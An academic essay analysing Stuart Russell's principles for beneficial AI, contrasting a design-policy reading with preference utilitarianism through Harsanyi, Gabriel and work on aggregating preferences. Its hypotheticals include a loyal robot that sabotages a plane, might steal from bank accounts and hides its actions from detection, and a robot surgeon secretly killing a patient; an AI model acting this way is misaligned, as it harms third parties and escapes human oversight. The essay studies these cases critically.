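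The three principles are Russell's answer to the brief. He means them as guidance for developers, not as laws for machines (p. 172), so they work like a building code, which builders follow. Robbie's makers need to build him so that he satisfies human preferences, but he doesn't need to contain a sentence about those preferences or believe that satisfying them is right. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell said that his objective was "to reorient the field of AI", and predicted that people would come to see the standard model as "a bad cramped way of doing engineering".

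Russell also responds to readers who take him for a moralist (pp. 177–178). He says he uses "value" in its technical sense from economics and AI, which is close to utility and covers anything "from pizza to paradise". He denies that the goal is to give machines "ethics" so that they can resolve moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which someone has to choose whether to kill one person to save others. He points out that a dilemma has good arguments on both sides, and that the survival of the human race is not a dilemma. Machines could resolve most dilemmas "the wrong way (whatever that is)" without catastrophe for humanity.

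The parenthesis is good evidence for the policy reading, because someone offering a moral theory would have a view about what the wrong way is. But the argument around it supports a weaker claim than the first principle. Engineers can try to prevent extinction without settling any moral dispute, but it doesn't follow that they can maximize the realization of human preferences that way. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes minimalist from maximalist conceptions of alignment. Minimalists want to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoid unsafe outcomes, while maximalists want to align it with the best scheme of values for a whole society or the world. Russell's remarks about dilemmas defend minimalism, but his first principle requires developers to maximize the realization of human preferences.

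The 2022 essay treats the principles as the beginnings of a technical standard. Russell wants researchers to agree first on "design templates" for provably beneficial AI, so that policy-makers know what sort of regulation might make sense. He expects economic incentives to favor strict standards, because one company's failure could damage its whole industry. In the book's example (p. 180), a domestic robot has hungry children to feed, finds the refrigerator empty, and cooks the family cat, and the bad publicity puts every maker of domestic robots out of business. He is less hopeful about enforcement, given how badly people have done at stopping malware. These would be odd concerns if he were offering a moral theory such as utilitarianism, which doesn't need a design template and isn't undermined when criminals ignore it.

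### The argument in steps

Russell doesn't number his premises, but his texts support something like this:

1. We want machines that help us get what we want, and we want to avoid catastrophes and stay in control.
2. We cannot write down what we want completely and correctly.
3. A highly capable machine with a fixed objective that differs from ours will pursue it at our expense and resist correction.
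4. A machine whose only objective is to satisfy our preferences, and which starts out uncertain about them and learns from our behavior, will help us and accept correction.
5. No other design that we could build would serve us as well.
6. So we should build machines of the kind in premise 4.

The "should" in step 6 is like the one in "If you want to catch the 8:15, you should leave now." It depends on what people want, whether or not they are right to want it. Someone who thinks preferences have no moral importance could still accept every premise, as long as she wants machines that help her. General skepticism about value might rule out even this kind of "should", but that is a question for metaethics.

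Premise 2 is hard to deny. Premise 4 holds under the conditions of the off-switch theorem and fails in some known cases, such as when the human makes too many mistakes or the robot starts out certain of something false.

Premise 5 gets the least support. In the podcast, Russell called his approach "the only way that works as machines become more intelligent". He did argue there against one alternative, "tool AI", which means building only systems for specific tasks. He said narrow projects often lead to general methods. For example, Yann LeCun's work on reading checks produced the convolutional neural networks that researchers later used to recognize objects in general. Russell also thinks many useful tools, such as a robot that looks after the dog while you are out, have to be agents.

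But premise 5 also has to rule out designs much closer to Russell's own, which keep the second and third principles but drop the requirement to maximize. Gabriel mentions "quantilizers", an idea from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for machines that are indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes and so don't aim for the very best. A developer worried mainly about catastrophe might prefer a quantilizer that was uncertain about human preferences and learned about them. Which design is safer is an open technical question, and the answer could count against the first principle even if no one objected to it on moral grounds.

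### Who "we" are

Every step of Russell's argument refers to "us", but it isn't always clear who that is. He says he wants machines that "give me the right pizza" and do not wipe out humanity by accident (p. 178), so the beneficiary changes from him to everyone within a sentence. He also says we should prefer to build machines that bring about "consequences that we prefer" (p. 217), but only a small number of people build advanced machines, and their preferences may differ from everyone else's. He says economic incentives favor systems that align themselves to "user preferences" (p. 179), and users are another group again.

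When the risk is extinction, it doesn't matter who "we" are. A builder whose machine destroys the world dies along with everyone else, so selfish builders and those who care about humanity have reason to take the same precautions. In the 2022 essay, a hypothetical Dr. Evil wants to take over the world, deploys a poorly designed AI system, and destroys the world instead. Even he has a reason to avoid that, but he would gladly have a well-designed assistance robot that served only him. If "we" means Dr. Evil throughout, the argument works about as well as before, and it leads to the conclusion that he should build such a robot.

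The change of beneficiary is harder to notice in Russell's example of a corrupt official, who demands bribes because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university (p. 179). Russell says that a machine observing him will learn how much he wants his children to succeed, and will find ways to help him that don't lower the well-being of others. Nothing in the example suggests that the official cares about other people's well-being, so this restriction makes sense only if the machine is already working for everyone.

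### The robot that delayed a plane

Russell recognizes the difficulty and uses an example to test the proposal that a robot should simply serve its owner (pp. 215–217). Harriet is due to meet the secretary-general at seven thirty, but she has forgotten a dinner at seven for her twentieth wedding anniversary. Her robot, Robbie, has already resolved the conflict by arranging a computer malfunction that delayed the secretary-general's plane. The secretary-general has apologized and offered to meet for lunch the next day.

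Russell says that if Harriet is scrupulous, Robbie will never delay planes, because she wouldn't want him to. If she doesn't care about other people, he will delay planes and may well steal from online bank accounts too.

Russell doubts that the law could contain such a robot. Under strict liability, Harriet or the manufacturer would pay for any harm Robbie did, just as dog owners in most American states are liable if their dog bites someone. Russell thinks Robbie would respond by making his actions undetectable. Even if the law somehow prevented outright crimes, Robbie would still cut in line at the supermarket, and would walk past someone having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting. Societies would have to pass hundreds of new laws every day to close the loopholes. Russell concludes that it is difficult to make loyal AI work unless it also considers the preferences of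 people other than its owner (p. 217).

But the loyal robot works very well for an indifferent Harriet, who keeps both her dinner and her meeting, even though it works badly for the secretary-general, the other passengers and the person having the heart attack, none of whom bought it. If "we" means Harriet, the means-end argument supports building this robot. Russell needs a further reason to build one that serves everyone.

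### What loyal machines would cost

One possible reason is that Harriet has neighbors with robots of their own. Russell says that the tricks of loyal machines "become intolerable when carried out on a large scale" (p. 216). Suppose that each of the 1,000 people in a town owns a robot. A loyal robot can gain its owner \$10 a day by methods that cost the other townspeople \$15 in total, spread evenly among them. A considerate robot avoids these methods. Harriet's daily gain or loss then depends on her own robot and on everyone else's:

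| | All other robots are loyal | All other robots are considerate |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet's robot is loyal | −\$5 | +\$10 |
| Harriet's robot is considerate | −\$15 | \$0 |

Harriet and everyone else are each \$10 a day better off with a loyal robot, whatever the others do. But if they all buy one, they each lose \$5 a day. They all therefore have a selfish reason to vote for a law that requires considerate robots, even though none of them has a selfish reason to buy one. This is a good argument for a shared standard, and it fits Russell's decision to address a whole field rather than individual buyers.

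The argument from social cost doesn't get as far as the first principle, though. The townspeople have a reason to ban robots that harm their neighbors, which is much less than requiring robots to maximize the satisfaction of everyone's preferences. The argument also depends on who bears the costs. If the \$15 falls on a village downriver, where people have no robots and no vote in the town, each townsperson gains \$10 and loses nothing. Even within the town, an owner whose unusually clever robot gains her \$20 a day while the others cost her \$15 is \$5 ahead, so she has a reason to vote against the law. The argument works among people of roughly equal power who live under the same government, while the first principle is supposed to cover everyone on Earth.

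Buyers' self-interest also counts against a fully impartial robot. In Russell's example, Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, and her robot, Robbie, tells her that people in Somalia need him more urgently and leaves (pp. 226–227). Russell says no one would buy such a robot, so no one would build it and humanity would get no benefit. He calls this the Somalia problem. He suggests Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps an amount related to what she paid for him.

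No single amount of loyalty seems right. Suppose an hour of Robbie's time does 100 times as much for someone in Somalia as it does for Harriet. To keep him at home, his makers would have to give Harriet's preferences more than 100 times the weight of a stranger's. With that weight, he would also delay the plane whenever Harriet's benefit was more than a hundredth of the total loss to everyone on board. Most buyers would probably like a robot that stays home to cook and doesn't delay planes. To build it, his makers would have to distinguish between harming strangers and failing to help them, which they can't do just by giving Harriet's preferences more weight.

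Russell mentions other possible solutions, which might allow a smaller weight. Society could compensate Harriet for Robbie's time, or robots could coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once. He is revising the design to fit what customers would accept, which is a normal way to revise a policy. A utilitarian might accept the same compromise but would see it as a concession to selfish customers, since Robbie would still do more good in Somalia.

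### The exchange in *Noema*

Another possible reason for serving everyone is that powerful machines will affect people who disagree about morality, and none of them should have to live under somebody else's values. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, raised a version of this worry in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, an essay about alignment in general. He argued that talk of aligning AI with human values ignores how much those values differ. He contrasted the individualism of Silicon Valley with China, where the internet regulator had demanded that AI-generated content "embody core socialist values". *Noema* published the essay on April 26, 2024, according to *To which values should an A.I. be aligned?*, a blog post that quoted it the next day. In an undated reply, which Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell said that the essay attacked a straw man.

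Russell said that no one he knows of in alignment believes in a single universal set of values to put into machines. Even a simple utilitarian AI that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect the plurality Gardels described. An action that affected only Chinese people would reflect their supposedly communitarian values, and one that affected only Americans would reflect their supposed individualism. If an action affected both groups and their preferences conflicted, any decision-maker would have to make tradeoffs, whether it was an AI system, the UN, Microsoft or God.

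This answers Gardels's charge. A robot can avoid cooking meat in a vegetarian household and cook it for the carnivores next door without having any view about meat, much as a chef learns to please different clients (p. 212). But adding up utilities is itself one way of making tradeoffs, and people disagree about that too. Some communitarians would deny that a society's good is a sum of individual utilities. Russell is right that someone has to make tradeoffs, but it doesn't follow that adding up utilities is the fair way to make them.

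### Gabriel's argument from disagreement

Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles for AI, not to identify the true moral theory and put it into machines. Each of the leading Western theories either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even if people became confident in one of them, they could not expect to persuade everybody else by evidence and reason. Gabriel takes this point from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about how to live. Developers who built AI around a single moral doctrine would be imposing it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.

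Gabriel therefore asks what principles people with different starting points could accept if they met as free and equal. They don't have to agree on the reasons. Some people support human rights because they think human life is sacred, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

Human rights are Gabriel's first candidate, since they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But rights against harm rule out certain actions without giving developers a goal, and people agree less about rights to goods such as health care. He also considers codes of AI ethics. A survey of 84 documents found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but with deep disagreement about what these words require. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia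 were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature.

Gabriel then uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. He thinks they would want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control and might insist on benefits for the worst-off. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested part of this in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who didn't know their position were more likely than those who did to choose principles that prioritize the worst-off, and to endorse such principles on reflection. The difference came from greater attention to fairness, not from political orientation or attitudes to risk.

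Gabriel is less hopeful about adding up individual views. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and impossibility theorems in the tradition of Kenneth Arrow show that any consistent rule for combining individual rankings violates at least one very mild condition. He also considers a democratic approach, in which people choose principles by voting and discussion.

In a 2022 essay, Gabriel wrote that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI systems, those systems must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. Gabriel and Keeling go further in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), arguing that aligning AI with human intentions, or making it helpful, honest and harmless, has a justification "of the wrong kind", because it gives too little weight to the need to justify AI systems to the people they affect.

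The delayed plane shows why this matters for Russell. Robbie's makers could truthfully tell the secretary-general that he had served Harriet's preferences very well, but that would give her no reason to be satisfied. They might add that total preference satisfaction had gone up, but she may believe that nobody is allowed to sabotage her plane for somebody else's dinner. Robbie would fail the standard set by *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), under which an AI system should serve society as well as its users, in keeping with principles that the society endorses. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* looks to institutions instead. People usually accept the decisions of unelected public health officials because the officials are under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasons that others can contest. If AI had to meet the same conditions, the secretary-general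 would at least have a way to contest Robbie's decision.

Gabriel's argument gives Russell a reason to count the villagers downriver, which self-interest did not, but it probably doesn't justify his first principle. Weidinger and colleagues' experiment suggests that people choosing fairly would often put the worst-off ahead of the largest total. A real process might turn out differently from the experiment, but Russell would have to accept whatever principle it produced, which might not be his own.

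### Neutrality between values

In discussing the economist John Harsanyi, who saw such principles as a guide for public decisions, Russell says that AI researchers "should definitely not be in the business of deciding what human preferences should be" (p. 220). In one respect, this is a refusal to take a moral position. A librarian can lend people whatever they ask for without thinking that all books are equally good, and a robot's makers can likewise design it to serve Harriet's preferences without thinking that all preferences are equally good.

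If two people want the only copy of a book, however, the librarian needs a rule. She could lend it to whoever asked first or to whoever needs it for an exam, but either rule favors some borrowers over others. Developers face the same choice when people's preferences conflict. Counting everyone's preferences equally is an attractive rule, but it is a moral view about whose preferences matter and how much, and many societies have rejected it.

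Counting moral convictions as preferences isn't neutral either. Russell says that a consequentialist approach gives some weight to people who believe strongly in a moral rule, because their unhappiness when someone breaks it is a real consequence, though not one of infinite weight (p. 218). But a pacifist thinks killing is wrong whether or not it makes pacifists unhappy, so developers who enter her belief into the calculation as an amount of unhappiness have set aside what she believes. They could truthfully say that they treat everybody's convictions the same way, but a utilitarian loses nothing by this treatment, since she already thinks that moral rules matter only for their consequences.

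Russell gives up strict neutrality at the end of the *Noema* exchange. He says that, by and large, if someone has a deeply held religious belief that requires killing you, "your right to life trumps their deeply held religious belief every time." He infers an upper bound on the weight we might give to such beliefs.

An upper bound is not enough. Suppose that each believer's preference for your death counts for at most $c$, and that your preference for staying alive counts for $L$. If there are $N$ believers and nobody else cares either way, the sum favors killing you as soon as

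$$N > \frac{L}{c}.$$

If your life counts a million times as much as one believer's preference, a million and one believers outweigh it. Your right prevails every time only if the believers' preference counts for nothing, or if the right limits what the machine may do however the preferences add up.

Russell could reply that the right to life is a summary of what people want, which would keep it within a policy based on preferences. He says something similar about killing one person to give their organs to five others, a policy that would make life "intolerably insecure for everyone on Earth" (p. 219). But on this view you would have a right to life only where enough people wanted you to have one, and a persecuted minority may not live in such a place. If Russell means "every time" literally, he is making a moral judgment about which preferences may count. The judgment is sensible, and developers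 would have to make it somewhere. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues more generally that preferences are evidence for alignment and not its final standard, and that alignment needs some procedure for "distinguishing legitimate pluralism from preventable harm."

Gabriel isn't neutral either, and he says so fairly openly. His approach starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which a believer in a caste hierarchy would reject. He also thinks developers may need to constrain AI where a society's practices are oppressive, even if those practices are widely supported there. He tries to make as few moral assumptions as he can, so that people with very different outlooks can accept his approach.

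Someone who reads the principles as a design policy could do the same and add a premise that everyone's preferences count for something. The policy would still not be a complete moral theory, just as elevator engineers don't need one to assume that passengers should survive. But few people dispute that assumption, whereas a company that could sell loyal robots to the town would have a financial reason to dispute the claims of the villagers downriver. The means-end argument would not show that the company was mistaken.

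## The case for reading the first principle as preference utilitarianism

A preference utilitarian could tell the company that it was mistaken, because in her theory the villagers downriver count as much as the townspeople who buy the robots, however much the company would earn by ignoring them. If Russell's first principle is a moral claim of this kind, it fills the gap in the means-end argument, but Russell then has to defend a moral theory that many people reject.

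*Human Compatible* offers considerable support for this reading. The first principle requires the machine to "maximize" something, which is more than helping people or keeping them from harm. When Russell first asks how the machine should trade one person's preferences against another's, he starts by treating everyone equally (p. 174). He considers the work of utilitarian philosophers directly relevant because they wanted a formula for making moral decisions on behalf of many people (p. 214). Under the heading "Utilitarian AI", he calls consequentialism, the view that one should judge choices by their expected consequences, the most relevant approach for understanding how to design AI systems (p. 217). He then suggests maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities as one plausible way to evaluate consequences that affect many people (p. 219), and says that Harsanyi's preference utilitarianism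 is "roughly consistent with the first principle of beneficial AI" (p. 220).

The word "maximize" gives less support to a utilitarian reading than it seems to. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argued that anyone who takes a beneficial AI to be an ethical AI is committed to the greatest good for the greatest number, and that a machine trained by reinforcement learning reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the pleasure it produces, since both look for the action that will bring the most of something. But a utilitarian maximizes everybody's good, while a reinforcement learner maximizes a reward signal that could stand for anything, including one person's convenience. The loyal robot that delayed the secretary-general's plane, for example, was maximizing only for its owner. The first principle looks utilitarian because Russell combines maximizing with equal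 treatment, and the main argument he cites for that combination is Harsanyi's.

### Preference autonomy

Harsanyi, a Nobel laureate and colleague of Russell's, rejected two older versions of utilitarianism in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). Bentham's version assumed that people always seek pleasure. Harsanyi objected that when he gives a friend a present, his main purpose is to please the friend, not himself. G. E. Moore wanted to maximize mental states of intrinsic worth, such as the enjoyment of art. Harsanyi replied that people plainly have other purposes, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they shouldn't.

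He replaced both with preference autonomy, the principle that in deciding what is good or bad for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." Russell endorses this theory of welfare. He sees no need for philosophers to stipulate what people's preferences should be, because "Humans can do that for themselves" (p. 220).

Harsanyi, though, distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behavior, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were calm enough. A man with a peanut allergy who orders a curry without knowing that it contains peanuts has a manifest preference for the curry and a true preference for something else. Harsanyi counted only true preferences, and he excluded spiteful ones even if they were true. Russell makes a similar distinction with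 his example of the losing chess player.

### Harsanyi's two arguments for adding up

Preference autonomy concerns one person at a time. Harsanyi had two main arguments for getting from there to a rule for many people. In the first, someone compares capitalism with socialism without knowing which position in society she would hold, and assumes an equal chance of each. If there are $n$ positions with utilities $U_1, \dots, U_n$, her expected utility under either system is

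$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i,$$

so a rational chooser will pick the system with the higher average utility. Rawls's veil of ignorance is nearly the same thought experiment, but Rawls avoided numerical probabilities and had people guard against the worst position, a rule that Harsanyi called highly irrational. The participants in Weidinger and colleagues' experiments, who often put the worst-off first when they didn't know their own position, were closer to Rawls.

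The second argument is the social aggregation theorem, which Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, first proved. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among lotteries obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function $U_i$ represents them.
2. The moral ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms, so a function $W$ represents it.
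3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is morally at least as good, and if someone also prefers it, it is morally better. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

It follows that

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,U_i, \qquad w_i > 0.$$

Russell states a weaker form of the third premise, that an agent acting for a population should be indifferent between two outcomes if everyone in the population is (p. 220). This weaker form is enough to derive the formula, but it allows some weights to be zero or negative.

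Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the plus sign comes from. In a simplified version of their example, Alice would like an apple and Bob would like a strawberry. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both of them get their fruit or neither does. In another, it decides which one of them gets it. Alice has a 50 percent chance of her apple either way, and Bob has a 50 percent chance of his strawberry. Both are therefore indifferent, and by the third premise the lotteries are equally good. If no fruit for anyone has a moral value of 0, then

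$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{both}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{Alice only}) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{Bob only}),$$

and so $W(\text{both}) = W(\text{Alice only}) + W(\text{Bob only})$.

In the same example, the first lottery always leaves Alice and Bob equal, while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself may prefer the first, even though neither Alice nor Bob does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics who accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes but reject it for lotteries.

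Others reject the second premise. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the only strawberry, and giving it to either would be equally good. The premise implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Alice. The economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that tossing a coin seems fairer. Russell describes Harsanyi's postulates as "fairly weak" (p. 220), but each of these objections comes from a common view about fairness.

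The theorem also doesn't imply that the weights are equal. A robot that gave Harriet a weight of 100 and everyone else a weight of 1 would satisfy all three premises. To rule out unequal weights, Harsanyi added a fourth premise, that $W$ must treat all individuals alike. Many people will accept this, but it is a separate moral premise, and without it the robot could give the villagers downriver less weight than Harriet.

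Some critics doubt that these utilities have any moral significance, since they come from people's choices among gambles. Harsanyi answered with the example of a man who pays \$5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning \$1,000. The prize is 200 times the price, but the man must value winning it at least 1,000 times as much as he minds losing \$5, perhaps because he needs a deposit for a car. His gamble shows how much the car matters to him. The example is convincing, but the argument is weaker for someone who gambles for fun. The objection is more serious for a moral theory, where the utilities must measure something that matters, than for a design policy, where they only have to predict what people will prefer.

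### Three people and two trips

Suppose Alice, Bob and Cleo share a robot, which has to book them all a weekend at the beach or in the mountains. Each person's utility for staying at home is 0, and their other utilities are as follows:

| | Beach | Mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 2 |
| Bob | 5 | 3 |
| Cleo | 1 | 6 |
| Sum | 12 | 11 |

The robot books the beach. Doubling Cleo's numbers, to 2 for the beach and 12 for the mountains, changes the sums to 13 and 17, so the robot books the mountains instead. Multiplying her numbers by anything more than 1.2 also makes it book the mountains.

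Cleo's choices can't show which numbers are right. Suppose she can choose between the beach for certain and a lottery that gives her the mountains with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves her at home. She takes the lottery if $6p > 1$ on the original scale, or if $12p > 2$ on the doubled scale. Both conditions reduce to $p > 1/6$, and the factor of 2 cancels in the same way for any other pair of lotteries. Oesterheld (2018) notes in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* that $u$ and $2u$ represent the same preferences equally well, but $2u$ makes them count for more in a sum.

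The zero points don't affect which sum is larger, because adding 10 to both of Cleo's utilities would add 10 to both sums. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that utilitarians therefore need a common unit for everyone's utilities but not a common zero. Equal weights have no definite meaning until someone fixes that unit, because doubling Cleo's numbers is the same as giving her a weight of 2. The unit of each scale is arbitrary, so, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe, one can build any set of weights into the scales and then add the utilities.

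This is especially awkward for Russell, because he thinks a preference that could never affect a choice is probably meaningless (p. 177). By that standard, the difference between Cleo's two scales is probably meaningless, yet the robot's booking depends on it. The problem doesn't arise with one human, because doubling all of Harriet's utilities never changes which action is best for her. An assistance game with a single human can therefore work without any way of comparing people.

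### Ways of fixing the scale

Russell suggests several ways to compare the strength of different people's preferences (p. 224). One is simply to assume that everyone has the same scale, for example by setting immediate death at 0 and a maximally happy life at 1 (p. 318). Another is to look at the brain. If Alice and Bob smile and smack their lips over a lollipop in the same way, and their neural responses are nearly identical, it would be odd to insist that one of them enjoys it a million times as much as the other. A third is to use a common unit such as time, by asking how many extra minutes people would wait in an airport departure lounge to get what they want.

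These methods can disagree. If the robot sets everyone's utility at 0 for staying at home and 1 for their favorite trip, the beach wins by about 2.17 to 1.93. But suppose Alice would wait 40 extra minutes to go to the beach instead of the mountains, Bob would wait 20, and Cleo would wait two hours to go to the mountains instead of the beach. Measured in minutes, the mountains win by an hour. Cleo may care more about the weekend than the others do, or she may just mind waiting less.

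Russell expects people's preference scales to differ, but typically not by very large factors. If so, a machine could rule out ruining Bob's life to save Alice from a pinprick. That would help a lot in avoiding catastrophe, but a machine that has to maximize the total needs much more precision, since a factor of 1.2 can change which option comes out best.

Harsanyi thought that people must constantly make such comparisons. If a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, someone must decide who needs it most. To do this, that person imagines being in each of the others' places, with their tastes and upbringing, and assumes that their basic psychological reactions would then be much like his or her own. Harsanyi admitted that nobody can test this assumption directly, but pointed out that we also rely on it when we believe that other people have feelings at all. He thought it illogical to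 accept the assumption for one purpose and reject it for the other. He also argued that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. He found comparisons hard when they involved tastes he couldn't share, such as other people's enjoyment of a very esoteric form of abstract art.

This is a good reply to someone who says that all comparisons are nonsense. But developers would still have to build the assumption of similarity into the machine, because the machine can't learn it by watching people choose. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses a different unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. That unit would suit Bentham's utilitarianism better than Harsanyi's, because people have preferences about many things besides their own happiness.

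The philosopher John Broome thinks that saying one benefit counts for more than another is making an ethical judgment that it would be better to bring about the first. In an online comment, Nebel doubts this and prefers to think there is some way of comparing people that is independent of such judgments. If Broome is right, developers who choose a scale are making a moral decision, even if they think of it as calibrating an instrument.

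### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone starts with the same factual beliefs, an assumption Russell says he left unstated (p. 221). He adds that any parent knows this isn't true even of siblings. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed what goes wrong without this assumption, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, developed the result.

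In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10 percent sure that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse. Neither cares about the color. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Before they see the cake, both prefer this second policy, which is in effect a bet.

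No robot with fixed weights would carry it out. Let Alice's weight be $r$ and Bob's $1-r$. Giving Alice the whole cake is worth $30r$, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth $30(1-r)$. The robot will give Alice everything only if $r$ is at least two thirds, and Bob everything only if $r$ is at most one third. These values don't depend on the color, so no single value of $r$ leads the robot to do both.

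To do what Alice and Bob both want, the robot has to change the weights as it learns. Desai and colleagues proved that after observations $o$, person $j$'s weight must be proportional to

$$w_j\,P_j(o),$$

where $w_j$ is the starting weight and $P_j(o)$ is the probability that the person's own beliefs gave to those observations. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27, against 20 for splitting it. If people share the same beliefs, the weights never move and Harsanyi's formula returns.

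Desai and colleagues also tried this in a small simulated world, where a robot crosses a frozen lake toward one of two goals. The first person wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always succeed. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2. The robot set out for goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned toward goal 1. Under the second person's beliefs, those eight successes had a probability of $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, so the first person's relative weight had grown about sixfold. When the researchers put the robot in a world where moves could fail, its first move failed. The first person had thought this impossible, so that person's weight fell to zero permanently.

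Russell concedes that the formula sounds inegalitarian (p. 221), and the frozen lake is a serious problem for a preference utilitarian. People who were certain of something false still have preferences, and nothing in preference utilitarianism allows a machine to stop counting them. The formula makes more sense as the terms of a contract. Desai and colleagues write about nations or couples who must agree on a robot before they use it. They checked how the losing party's expectations fall as the robot gives that party's preferences less weight, because the party might be tempted to end the cooperation.

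*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Critch and Russell among those who use Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up people's preferences. This is only partly right, because Critch and Russell's main result is that the theorem's fixed weights fail when people's beliefs differ.

### Can one object to consequentialism by its consequences?

Russell says it is incoherent to object to consequentialism for having undesirable consequences (p. 218). If following it seems to lead to something terrible, someone must have misapplied it. For example, Harriet wants to get to the top of Everest, but she also wants the challenge of climbing it. A Robbie who carried her up would be misapplying consequentialism, because he would have left out some of the consequences.

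He answers the organ-transplant case in the same way (p. 219). If surgeons could kill a healthy visitor to save five patients, everyone would live in fear, so a utilitarian wouldn't consider such a policy. This is a strong answer if the killing is practised openly. Each operation saves four lives on balance. If each life is 80 years long, that gain comes to less than three minutes per person in a country of 60 million, and the fear of being next could easily outweigh it.

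But suppose a robot surgeon kills the visitor and makes his death look natural, so that nobody is afraid because nobody knows he was killed. Russell can hardly dismiss this as far-fetched, since he warns that a loyal robot would learn to act without being detected (p. 216).

Harsanyi replied by applying the utilitarian test to general rules instead of single acts. In his example, 1,000 voters support an important measure and 800 oppose it. If the supporters judge each act separately, most will stay at home, because one vote is very unlikely to decide the result, and the measure will fail. If they choose a rule for all of them to follow, they will all vote and the measure will pass. Harsanyi also required whoever chooses the rule to assume that everyone would know it. A rule that permits secret killings would fail this test, because people would be afraid.

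Russell's reply also refers to a "policy", and judging policies rather than single acts suits machines quite well, because a manufacturer installs the same software in millions of robots and people are likely to find out eventually what it does. Roff objects that theories of this kind tend to collapse into judging single acts. A utilitarian who can see that breaking a rule would do more good has trouble explaining why she should keep it.

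A deontologist, who thinks that some acts are wrong apart from their consequences, has a more basic answer. She can accept that killing the visitor would have the best consequences overall and still say that it wrongs him, because he has a claim not to be killed for his organs, however many patients need them. This objection isn't incoherent, because it doesn't appeal to undesirable consequences. She would add that Russell reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, since killing the visitor is wrong because of what it does to him, not because of the anxiety it would cause 60 million strangers.

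Russell could reply that violating a right is itself a consequence that a machine can count. But if "consequences" include everything anyone might object to, consequentialism no longer rules anything out. Even a machine that refused to kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences of refusing, would count as consequentialist if it gave such killings an infinite negative value. Russell doesn't want that, since he says breaking a moral rule has only finite weight. He also accepts that consequentialism alone doesn't settle how to measure the desirability of consequences (p. 223). So even if his defense of consequentialism succeeded, he would still need an argument for measuring consequences by the sum of everyone's preferences.

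Russell has another argument that applies only to machines (p. 217). Without evidence that machines are self-aware, he sees little sense in building ones that follow moral rules when the consequences are "highly undesirable for humanity". This is a fair answer to anyone who wants Robbie to avoid wrongdoing for Robbie's own sake. But the deontologist wants the rule for the visitor's sake, so it doesn't matter to her whether Robbie is self-aware. Many deontologists also allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe, and losing five people instead of one is not a catastrophe for humanity.

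### Where Russell departs from the theory

Preference utilitarianism applies to everyone, but Russell's principle binds only machines. In his view, people's rights can limit what they owe to others, and machines have no such rights (p. 214). Robbie may therefore have to destroy himself to save a stranger, while Harriet normally would not have to.

A utilitarian can explain part of this difference. Harsanyi saw that a strict version of his theory would forbid people to read a novel whenever they could do more good by looking after the poor. His remedy was to count the value that people place on choosing freely. If the most useful act would produce a social utility of $W^*$ and reading the novel would produce $W^{**}$, then reading is permissible as long as

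$$W^{**} + V \ge W^*,$$

where $V$ is the value of free choice. For Harriet, $V$ is positive. For Robbie, who attaches no value to his own life or freedom, it is presumably zero, so he always has to do the most useful thing. But if the stakes exceed $V$, Harriet has to put down her novel too. If she has a right to her evening, as Russell's remark suggests, she doesn't need to do this calculation first.

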